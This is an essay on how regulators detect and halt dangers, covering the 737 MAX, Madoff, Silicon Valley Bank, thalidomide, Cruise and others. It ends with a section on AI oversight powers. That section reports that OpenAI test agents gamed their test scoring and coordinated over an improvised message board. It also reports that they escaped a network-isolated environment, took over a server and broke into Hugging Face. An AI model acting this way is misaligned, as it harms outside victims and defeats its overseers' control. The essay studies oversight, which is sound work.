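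The FAA defended its record in *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), its testimony to Congress. It said that "fact-based, data-driven decision making" had guided its response to both crashes, and that American airlines had had one passenger death in more than 90 million flights over ten years. Dickson told the committee that the FAA did not know the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it did its analysis. Bahrami said that pilots were part of the system and that the FAA relied on them to do certain things. An FAA representative also argued that such analyses often overstate the danger, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Clear from the beginning’*.

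The committee replied that Dickson had contradicted himself. In later written answers, he said the FAA had known after the Lion Air crash that a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down, and that it had already decided on a design change when it issued the directive. *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (Polek, 2019) reported that the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, also attacked the assumption that 99 of 100 crews would react correctly within 10 seconds amid a "cacophony" of alarms. Boeing's own test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to react.

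The committee's argument about December is more convincing. The FAA did not need a final accident report to know that MCAS was dangerous, and the same representative told the Washington Examiner that an unsafe condition had been clear from the beginning. Detection therefore took about nine days, and the FAA spent the remaining four months deciding how much risk to accept.

In March, the FAA kept the aircraft flying while it waited for data showing that the plane was unsafe, which is also hard to defend. The FAA's assumptions implied only about a 1% chance of another MCAS crash by 10 March. The second crash could have had an unrelated cause, but it gave the FAA good reason to doubt those assumptions before anyone had compared the flights. The other regulators had no better data, but they grounded the aircraft until someone could show that it was safe.

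### Bernard Madoff and the SEC

Bernard Madoff ran a respected brokerage and also managed money for wealthy clients, charities and investment funds. The money management was a Ponzi scheme, in which he paid earlier investors with money from later ones and invented the profits. He confessed in December 2008. Senators put the fraud at $50 billion, including the invented profits.

Harry Markopolos, an investment analyst in Boston, sent the SEC a complaint about Madoff in May 2000 and further versions in March 2001 and October 2005. In the 2005 version, *The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud*, he listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". The SEC dismissed the first two versions entirely, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*.

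One of the warning signs concerned options, contracts that give the buyer a right to buy or sell at a set price. Madoff claimed to hold shares and to use options to limit his gains and losses. Employees at another investment firm worked out why this could not be true, in e-mails that SEC examiners found in April 2004:

1. If Madoff bought his options on an exchange, the exchange's trading volume should have been large enough to include them, and it was not.
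2. If he bought them privately, someone had to be selling them to him, and nobody could plausibly have sold so many.
3. He was therefore misrepresenting his options trading.

#### What the examiners checked

After Madoff confessed, the SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, investigated how the agency had handled the case. He told the Senate that the SEC had received six substantive complaints since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations, but had never checked Madoff's trading with an independent third party (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*).

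In 1992 the SEC suspected that an associate of Madoff's was running a Ponzi scheme. It made sure the associate's customers got their money back, but did not ask whether Madoff had taken that money from other clients. Its examiners got records of the Depository Trust Company, which tracks who owns shares, from Madoff instead of from the company. Kotz thought there was an "excellent chance" that asking the company directly would have exposed the fraud that year.

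In 2004 and 2005, two SEC offices examined Madoff at the same time without knowing about each other, until Madoff told one of the teams. Both concentrated on front-running, in which a broker trades for itself before carrying out a customer's order. One team drafted a letter asking the brokers' self-regulatory body for trading data, but never sent the letter because the team decided that reviewing the data would take too long. An official supervising the other team contacted a financial institution that Madoff claimed to use for his trades and asked about activity in his account during a particular period. The institution replied that there had been none, but the official did not follow up or tell the examiners.

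The SEC's enforcement staff opened an investigation in January 2006 in response to Markopolos's 2005 complaint. According to the SEC, the staff focused partly on whether Madoff should have registered as an investment adviser, although Markopolos had explained why Madoff's returns could not be real. Madoff gave investigators his account number at the Depository Trust Company, but they did not use it to check his trades. Kotz called this "perhaps the most egregious failure" of the investigation, Benefits Canada reported.

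#### Why they believed him

Kotz found that many of the staff were inexperienced and that investigators distrusted Markopolos. Insurance Journal's *Documents Reveal How SEC Botched Madoff Securities Investigations* (2009) quotes one investigator who wrote that Markopolos's motives were "to make money by uncovering the alleged fraud". Another had "qualms about a self identified independent fraud analyst". Madoff, by contrast, had served on SEC advisory committees. According to The Washington Times (2009), Kotz told senators that junior investigators had been "too trusting" of Madoff and had lacked support from their supervisors. Kotz found no evidence that any financial or personal connection with Madoff had influenced the examinations.

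An informant's motive is a fair reason to check a claim, but not to reject it. BaFin made a similar mistake with the people who accused Wirecard. This warning looks clearer now than it did among all the other complaints the SEC received, many of them presumably worthless. That would be a good excuse for failing to begin a long investigation, but it is a poor one here because the SEC had already opened several and needed only to send a letter to the right company.

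In the Madoff case, the SEC had evidence for 16 years and the power to obtain more, but it did not detect the fraud. The case differs from the 737 MAX because the SEC never got as far as deciding whether to stop a danger it recognised. Senator Richard Shelby doubted that a bigger budget would solve this. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), he argued that the SEC was making poor use of the information and staff it already had.

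### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served mainly technology and life sciences companies. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, when those companies had plenty of cash. The bank invested much of their deposits in long-term bonds. Most of the deposits were too large for federal deposit insurance to cover in full, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

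Bonds bought when interest rates are low lose value when rates rise. A $100 ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth about $80 once new bonds pay 4%. A bank that keeps the bond for ten years still gets its $100 back. If depositors want their money sooner, the bank may have to sell the bond and take the $20 loss.

#### From finding to enforcement

Bank supervisors have several steps available to them. They can make an informal comment or issue a formal finding that the bank must correct a problem. They can also downgrade the bank's rating, agree a memorandum of understanding in which the bank promises specific repairs, or issue a binding order. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review describes how slowly its supervisors moved through these steps:

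| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2017 onwards | The bank repeatedly exceeds its own limits on interest rate risk |
| 2020 to 2022 | Supervisors see weaknesses in how it manages that risk, but at first only comment on them |
| November 2021 | Supervisors issue six findings on whether it could meet withdrawals, but keep that rating satisfactory |
| July 2022 | It begins to fail its own tests of whether it could survive a loss of deposits |
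| August 2022 | Supervisors downgrade the bank for the first time since at least 2017 |
| November 2022 | They issue a formal finding on interest rate risk |
| 10 March 2023 | The bank fails before receiving the memorandum of understanding |

The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had spent more than seven months on the memorandum, and the draft cited in the review is dated the day the bank failed. They treated the failed tests as an operational problem, although the review concluded that failing the tests broke a Federal Reserve rule and should have led supervisors to demand immediate action. In mid-February, staff had briefed the Federal Reserve's Board on the effects of rising interest rates and named the bank as an example of a large firm with "significant safety and soundness risks".

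On 8 March Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day ($42 billion according to California's banking regulator), and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March. In 2008, by comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days. California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on the morning of 10 March, two days after the announcement, which left no time for a process that took months.

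Delivering the memorandum a few months earlier might not have saved the bank. By late 2022 the bonds had already lost value, so an order to sell them might have brought forward the announcement that started the run. Supervisors could have done more good in 2021 by limiting the bank's purchases of long-term bonds or making it keep more cash. But they were less worried then, and in May 2021 they rated its ability to meet withdrawals "strong".

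#### The Federal Reserve's review of itself

The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed Silicon Valley Bank's managers and directors first, but accepted that its own supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". It described their approach as too deliberative and too dependent on consensus. The San Francisco Reserve Bank could change ratings itself but usually sought agreement from the Board's staff in Washington, and it needed their approval for enforcement against a bank of this size.

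The review also blamed a change in supervisory culture and the looser rules adopted after a 2018 law. Staff said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, though no formal policy required this and the legal burden of proof had not changed. In 2021 supervisors told the bank to expect a memorandum about its information technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not support it.

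The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* objected that the review blamed the 2018 reform instead of inflation and the Federal Reserve's own rapid interest rate increases. Those increases did reduce the bonds' value. But other banks faced the same rates, and Silicon Valley Bank had removed financial contracts that would have protected it against them. The rate increases therefore explain the timing of the losses in 2022 better than the extent of this bank's exposure.

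The claim about culture deserves more doubt. The banking blogger bankregblog called the review's most interesting conclusions its "most nebulous" in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*. The evidence comes largely from interviews with staff, who had an interest in blaming their superiors. Michael Barr, who led the review, had taken charge of supervision in July 2022, and the review traced the change in culture to his predecessor's time. The dropped memorandum is a concrete example, but the review conceded that the overall effect was difficult to judge. A separate inquiry by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), recommended guidance requiring supervisors to assess future risks as well as current financial results.

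#### Bank supervision since 2025

American bank regulators have since moved towards intervening less often and on narrower grounds. In October 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed limiting formal findings mainly to practices that could cause material financial harm. The Federal Reserve told its examiners that autumn to concentrate on material financial risks and pay less attention to procedures and paperwork. It also planned to cut its supervision staff in Washington by about 30% by the end of 2026.

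The failure of Silicon Valley Bank partly supports this approach. The bank's 31 findings covered many subjects, including governance and technology, but supervisors issued none on interest rate risk until four months before it failed. Fewer findings might have made that risk easier to see. But examiners who must show material harm may again wait for more evidence, and the best time to act on this bank was before it had lost any money.

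In November 2025 the Federal Reserve also relaxed its test of whether a large bank is "well managed", a status that affects which businesses it can buy. A bank can now pass with a mildly deficient rating in one of three areas if the other two are satisfactory. Silicon Valley Bank would have passed with the ratings it held in August 2022.

### Why the power went unused

Greater legal power, such as a stronger right to demand records, would not have made up for the SEC's lack of skill, because it would have gone to the same examiners, who already had Madoff's account number. The SEC found that its enforcement staff did not always seek help from colleagues who might have understood his trading. Training helps, but requiring examiners to always confirm a client's investments with an outside institution may help more, because they can do so without understanding options or suspecting a famous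 man of fraud. In 2009 the SEC began to require surprise checks by independent accountants on many advisers who control their clients' money.

The FAA's problem was its decision rule, which accepted a known danger for a limited time if the calculated risk was low enough. Such a rule can be sensible, since grounding aircraft for every fault would stop a great many flights. It becomes dangerous when the calculation depends on one guess and nobody checks what happens if the guess is wrong. The FAA could change the rule without new powers, for example by requiring a grounding whenever a plausible change in one assumption makes another crash likely before the repair. Congress could also make the changed rule compulsory, which would oblige the FAA to use a power it already has.

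Fear of being wrong seems to have mattered most at the Federal Reserve, where supervisors kept gathering evidence of problems they had already found. The power to order an interim stop can help with this fear, because regulators can use it before they have proof. But these supervisors mainly expected resistance from their own superiors, so a new statute would have done little for them unless those superiors were willing to defend an early decision that later looked mistaken.

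Of the causes of this inaction, new law could do most to reduce the regulator's dependence on the firm. The FAA relied on Boeing's engineers to certify the aircraft, on Boeing's account of MCAS, and partly on Boeing's evidence when deciding whether to ground the aircraft. A broader right to ask questions would have helped only a little, because the FAA did not know there had been a simulator test. Requiring Boeing to report such results would have helped more. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including about systems like MCAS, and tightened the FAA's control over the certification work it delegates to them.

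The Federal Reserve also had no deadline for escalating an unresolved finding. The mine safety regulator similarly went more than 30 years without successfully using its toughest sanction. A law can set such a deadline, but it also needs a good trigger. Since 1991, American regulators have had to take increasingly severe action as a bank's capital falls below set levels. Silicon Valley Bank never fell below those levels, because the rules let it leave unrealised bond losses out of the calculation. At the end of 2022, it had about $15 billion of such losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its equity.

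## Fast stops, and what false alarms cost

Nearly every overseer described so far acted too late. In four other American cases, officials held back or halted a product before anyone fully understood the danger.

| Case | Trigger | Power used | Who bore most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, 1960–62 | Weak safety data, then reports of nerve damage | Withholding approval for sale | The company that wanted to sell it |
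| DC-10, 1979 | A crash, then cracks in other aircraft | Suspending approval of the design | Airlines and their passengers |
| Boeing 787, 2013 | Two battery failures in nine days | Emergency airworthiness directive | Boeing and its customers, especially two Japanese airlines |
| Cruise robotaxis, 2023 | A badly injured pedestrian and an incomplete account of the accident | Immediate suspension of permits | Cruise, its staff and its owner |

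### Thalidomide before it went on sale

In September 1960 the drug company William S. Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The sedative was already popular in Europe. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency a month earlier. It was the second application she had handled, and the company expected an easy decision, according to WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024).

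Under a 1938 law, companies had to submit safety tests before selling a drug, but they could go ahead if the FDA did not object within 60 days. The FDA could refuse a drug just because the company had not tested it adequately, so Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* overstates Kelsey's burden when it says that she had to prove the drug unsafe to turn it down. Kelsey told Merrell that its application was incomplete, and the 60 days began again when the company sent more material.

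The application relied on anecdotes where it needed clinical data. Kelsey's husband, a government pharmacologist, called one part of it "meaningless pseudoscientific jargon", according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. Merrell wanted to start selling before Christmas, the best season for sedatives, and kept calling Kelsey. She later rejected a second set of studies. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) quotes her view that "the responsibility for releasing a drug is ours, not theirs".

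In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in the hands and feet of long-term thalidomide users. That May she wrote to Merrell that it had apparently known about the problem and had not disclosed it frankly. The company's representative thought her letter "slightly libelous", she recalled in a memoir quoted by WTOP. She also asked for evidence that the drug was safe during pregnancy. Late in 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

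Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market for reasons other than birth defects, which she had not predicted. The delay lasted long enough for the decisive evidence to arrive from countries where the drug was already on sale. It cost Merrell sales and denied patients a new sleeping pill, though they had other sedatives. If Kelsey had needed proof of harm, as the EPA did for asbestos, Merrell could have sold thalidomide throughout that year.

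Her power did not cover the loosely run trials for which Merrell had already given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets. The FDA barely controlled such trials, and at least 17 affected babies were born in the United States. According to the FDA, the near disaster helped bring about the 1962 Drug Amendments, which made companies wait for the agency's approval. A drug could no longer go on sale because a reviewer had missed a deadline.

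### Two grounded fleets

On 25 May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 taking off from Chicago lost its left engine and the pylon that attached it to the wing. The plane crashed, killing all 271 people aboard and two on the ground. Investigators found that the airline's mechanics had been using a forklift to remove the engine and pylon in one piece, which saved time but could crack the pylon. McDonnell Douglas, the plane's manufacturer, had recommended removing the engine before the pylon.

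The FAA ordered inspections within days. After inspectors found cracks in aircraft that had already passed the first checks, the agency suspended the DC-10's type certificate, its approval of the design, on 6 June. This kept all 138 American DC-10s on the ground until 13 July. A federal judge had ordered the FAA the day before the suspension to ground the fleet, so the decision was not entirely the agency's own.

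Some of the evidence suggests the grounding was a false alarm. The damage came mainly from a maintenance method that only some airlines used, and European regulators let their airlines fly the DC-10 again before the FAA did. But inspectors found the same damage on several other aircraft, which were not safe to fly. The NTSB also blamed the design. When the engine tore away, it severed hydraulic lines, and the panels that gave the left wing extra lift at low speed retracted. The loss of the engine also cut power to the captain's stall warning. A crew could therefore lose control of an aircraft that might still have been able to fly.

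The grounding was too broad, but it was not a false alarm, because the hazard was real. The FAA could have grounded only the aircraft whose engines and pylons had been removed together during maintenance, if it had known in time which ones they were. Continental Airlines had damaged two of its DC-10s in the same way in the six months before the crash. It repaired them without telling the FAA, and the rules did not clearly require it to. With better reporting, the FAA could have grounded fewer aircraft, and done so sooner.

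The Boeing 787 had been in service for little more than a year when a battery caught fire in a parked aircraft in Boston on 7 January 2013. Four days later the transport secretary, Ray LaHood, said the 787 was safe and that he would have no reservations about boarding one. On 16 January a battery failure forced another 787 to land in Japan, and the FAA grounded the American fleet the same day, although nobody had died.

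The FAA's order grounding the Boeing 787, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2013), states that the cause of the battery failures was still under investigation. The agency skipped the usual public comment period and required airlines to modify the battery system, or take other approved action, before the next flight. Airlines had to show that the batteries were safe (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *FAA grounds Boeing 787 Dreamliners*, 2013). Six years later, the FAA waited for evidence that the 737 MAX was unsafe before grounding it. Ali Bahrami, who had signed the 787 order, was by then running aviation safety at the FAA.

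The FAA could see that something was badly wrong without knowing the cause. Boeing had predicted that a battery would produce smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but the fleet had two failures in fewer than 100,000 hours, at least 200 times the predicted rate.

The 787 was also easier for the FAA to ground. Only six were American, and the agency wrote that it had no data for estimating the cost. All Nippon Airways had stopped flying its 17 and Japan Airlines its seven, according to Scientific American's *Lithium-Ion Battery Fires Could Turn Boeing Dreamliner into a Nightmare*. The Independent reported that about 50 stood idle worldwide. A columnist in the industry publication AIN accepted the need for a grounding but objected to using a directive that offered airlines no fix. The columnist wanted action against the type certificate, as in 1979, though either measure would have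 grounded the aircraft.

In April the FAA approved a battery with better insulation between its cells and a steel case that vented smoke outside the aircraft. Investigators still had not established why the earlier batteries failed. Boeing got its aircraft back into service by showing that it could make a failure less likely and contain one if it happened.

### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

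Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August 2023, after one of them collided with a fire engine, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet there, and the company agreed.

On the evening of 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

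Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), the video officials saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the taxi had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the longer video on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the accident and 11 days after receiving the longer video.

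Under its rules, the DMV must suspend a driverless testing permit immediately if public safety requires it. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but asking would not lift the suspension. The DMV therefore had an interim stop power that the mine safety regulator lacked in practice. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave no end date, but it let Cruise continue testing with a safety driver. That made the stop less disruptive and gave the company a way to improve its software.

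Cruise disputed what officials had seen. It hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). The firm found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meeting with the DMV. It concluded that staff had played or tried to play the full video, that a poor internet connection may have hidden the dragging, and that nobody had pointed it out. City officials who saw the video clearly that day asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath.

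Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) cautioned that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that the report did not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Cruise later admitted giving federal road safety officials a false record with intent to influence their investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). That record was separate from the DMV meeting, but the admission makes it harder to believe that a bad connection was the whole problem.

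The fault in the software was real, so the suspension was not a false alarm. By early November Cruise had developed an update that would have kept the car still. If Cruise had described the dragging to the DMV on 3 October, it might have faced a shorter suspension. Because it did not, the DMV could not rely on its account of anything else.

Cruise chose to stop driverless operations in every city and recalled the software on 950 vehicles. It laid off many staff, and its chief executive left. The utilities commission fined it $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. The suspension was legally temporary, but the business did not recover from the suspension and the scandal around it.

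### How many alarms are false

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner tried to count mistaken regulations. They collected 88 alleged false alarms from books, articles and interviews. They counted a false alarm as genuine only if a regulator had imposed a restriction or taken other protective action, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist. For that evidence, they looked first at reviews by international expert bodies, then at national reviews, and at journal articles if there were neither.

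| Their verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Scientists still don't know | 32 |
| No regulator acted | 11 |
| Critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four were warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, the FDA's reluctance to allow food irradiation, the planting of extra corn to guard against a crop disease, and the 1976 mass vaccination campaign against swine flu. Only the saccharin and irradiation cases involved restricting a product, and none of the four was a temporary stop like a grounding.

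Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the analysis for labelling highly uncertain risks as real, which could hide false alarms. For example, he objected that it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. An article published by Cambridge Network called the confidence judgement subjective and the European Environment Agency "an organisation with a mission". The agency does have a position. In another chapter of the volume, *More or less precaution?*, it attributes much of the opposition to precaution to vested interests.

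Cox's objection is the more useful one because other researchers can check it case by case. Hansen and Tickner published the full list and accept that others might sort the cases differently. The 32 uncertain cases could change the result. If regulators had acted in eight of them and the risks proved not to exist, false alarms would triple from four to 12.

Even if all 88 cases were sorted perfectly, they would not show what share of regulations are mistaken, because they are a list of complaints and nobody counted the restrictions that drew none. A low number of false alarms could also mean that regulators wait too long for proof. Hansen and Tickner suggest that agencies have concentrated on avoiding false alarms and so miss more real hazards.

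### Drug lag

Requiring proof of safety before sale stopped thalidomide, but it also delays useful drugs. The people harmed by these delays are hard to identify, because a patient who dies of a heart attack rarely knows that a drug sold abroad might have prevented it.

In the early 1970s William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, showed that many drugs reached British patients years before American ones, a difference that became known as the drug lag. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 amendments had more than halved the number of new drugs introduced each year. He put the net loss to patients at the equivalent of a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases. Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries, and that many of the missing drugs might have had little value.

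Estimates of lives lost vary even more. Dale Gieringer, a policy analyst, calculated in 1985 that FDA delays caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths a decade, while the agency's extra strictness compared with other countries saved 5,000 to 10,000 lives. Such totals depend heavily on a few drugs. Wardell thought one heart drug, practolol, could save 10,000 Americans a year. But practolol damaged the eyes and abdominal lining of some patients, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. A fair estimate would have to count those injuries as well as the benefits of safer drugs of the same type that also arrived late.

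Better evidence comes from 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers and the agency agreed to meet deadlines. In 2008 Tomas Philipson and other economists estimated that faster access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, compared with at most 56,000 lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. The same year, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and his colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems afterwards, though FDA staff disputed their data. Both findings could be right, because extra reviewers can speed up good decisions even if deadlines encourage some hasty ones.

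By the 2010s the FDA was approving most new drugs before European regulators did, even though companies still had to prove safety first, so the burden of proof explains only part of the lag. More staff can shorten a review without lowering the standard, just as more judges could have shortened the mine operators' appeals.

### When a temporary stop is worth its cost

An overseer can compare the two kinds of mistake with a simple rule. A temporary stop is worthwhile when

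p × H > C

Here p is the probability that the hazard is real, H is the harm that stopping would prevent if it is, and C is the cost of stopping. Stopping is justified when p is at least C/H.

If the hypothetical heater is dangerous, it injures ten people a month. At an assumed cost of $100,000 per injury, a three-month halt would then avoid $3 million of harm. If the halt costs the maker and its customers $200,000 a month, or $600,000 in total, stopping is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above 20%.

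A regulator that always acts when the chance of real danger is just over 20% will be wrong almost four times out of five, yet each of those stops will still have been a good decision. We therefore can't judge whether a regulator is too cautious by counting false alarms without knowing what losses they caused and how much harm the correct stops prevented.

A rough calculation for the 787 shows how close such a decision can be. If grounding costs $50,000 per aircraft per day, grounding 50 aircraft for 100 days costs $250 million. A crash that killed 250 people, at $10 million per life, would cost $2.5 billion, so grounding breaks even if it prevents a 10% chance of a crash. At ten hours a day, the fleet would have flown 50,000 hours in those 100 days and had about one more battery failure at the rate seen so far. On these assumptions, grounding was worthwhile if more than one in ten such failures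 would destroy an aircraft. Nobody knew the true share, but one in ten was plausible for a fire on board in flight.

#### Stops that are hard to undo

The calculation changes if a stop causes lasting damage. If three months without sales bankrupts the heater company, the stop might cost $5 million. That is more than the $3 million of harm avoided in those three months, so that harm alone would not justify the stop, even if the regulator were certain of the danger. The regulator could instead halt sales of one model, or let sales continue with a warning. Cruise similarly had the option of testing with a safety driver, although that was not enough to save the business.

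Some precautions are hard to undo, and a vaccination can't be undone at all. In 1976 one adviser on swine flu suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The government could have thrown away the stored vaccine if it wasn't needed, but officials feared that distributing it after those signs appeared would take too long, and the government vaccinated 40 million people. The epidemic never came. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the rate was higher among vaccinated people.

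#### Learning during the stop

A stop can also be worthwhile because it produces evidence sooner. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that the heater is dangerous, so the expected harm from each month of sales is $100,000. A test will settle the question, and the regulator will then clear the heater or ban it.

| Choice | Time until the test result | Expected cost while waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sales and test | 1 month | $200,000 |
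| Continue sales and test at once | 1 month | $100,000 |
| Continue sales while the maker delays the test | 12 months | $1.2 million |

If the test would happen just as quickly with or without a stop, continuing sales is cheaper. A stop is better if the maker would otherwise put off the test, because a company that is losing sales has a strong reason to finish it. Boeing got a redesigned battery approved about three months after the 787 was grounded. This is weak evidence at most that the grounding sped up the work, since the company might have worked just as fast with the aircraft flying.

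A temporary stop can keep causing losses after investigators have learned what they needed to know. It therefore needs a review date or a stated test for lifting it. The grounded DC-10 and 787 returned to service within months, but the American cancer warning on saccharin, which was based on tumours in rats, lasted from 1977 until 2000.

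## Who can detect and who can stop an AI deployment in 2026

California could take Cruise's driverless taxis off the road because the company needed a permit to run them. The United States, Britain and the European Union don't require a permit to train or release a large AI model. The developer can switch its model off at any time, but most outsiders who look for dangers in it can only publish what they find or ask someone else to act.

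Detecting and stopping AI deployments became a practical problem in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. The break-ins happened while the companies were testing or training models, a stage that existing rules barely cover.

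### Powers in December 2026

| Body | What it may inspect | What companies must tell it | Can it suspend a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company | Everything | Not applicable | Yes, immediately |
| Outside evaluators | What the company agrees to show | Nothing | No |
| UK AI Security Institute and US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Models that companies choose to submit | Nothing | No |
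| European Commission | Documents and the model itself | Serious incidents, "without undue delay" | Yes, on the EU market |
| California | Records, through an investigation or lawsuit | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Not directly |
| New York, from January 2027 | Records, through an investigation or lawsuit | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Not directly |
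| Federal Trade Commission | Company records | Nothing | Only after a hearing or through a court |
| Auditors under the White House accord | What the company agrees to show | Nothing enforceable | No |

The European Commission has the strongest powers, and they are new. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that until 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office could only engage informally with the companies. In May, according to KFGO, OpenAI was offering the Commission access and Anthropic had not got that far. Since August the AI Office has been able to use these parts of the EU's AI Act:

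- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself, including through the source code, if the documents are not enough or it suspects a large-scale risk.
- Article 93 lets it ask a company to correct a breach, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Article 101 lets it fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing a request under the other three articles can also lead to a fine.

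These powers suit a product that is already on sale. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but the Commission says the makers of the most advanced models have duties from the start of a large training run. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, as saying that using the powers on unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions". Even if the Commission is right about the duties, recalling a model from the European market would not stop a test inside a company's own data centre.

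California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February of breaking the law when it released a coding model. OpenAI denied the accusation, and the state's justice department would not say whether it was investigating.

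New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter reporting deadline but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Federal oversight is mostly voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models that companies submit. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. NDTV Profit described the accord as legally unenforceable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand records and sue over unfair or deceptive business practices. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the FTC was investigating the industry.

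The US federal government used export controls to keep Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for 18 days in June, according to Tom's Hardware, until the company added a filter that blocked one technique for finding software flaws. So a government can stop a deployment quickly when it has a law that applies. But export law controls who receives a technology, so it is poorly suited to stopping a model that has never left the company.

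### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, in an environment that should have had no internet access. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so that the test would show the models' full abilities. Its own technical report gives these dates (OpenAI published it in August):

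| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, an OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | After an alert, staff trace suspicious activity to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken over an internal server, and shut it down |
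| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and begins containing them |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and its relatives |

The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, explains the agents' goals in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and looked for ways to cheat the test's scoring. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

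Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

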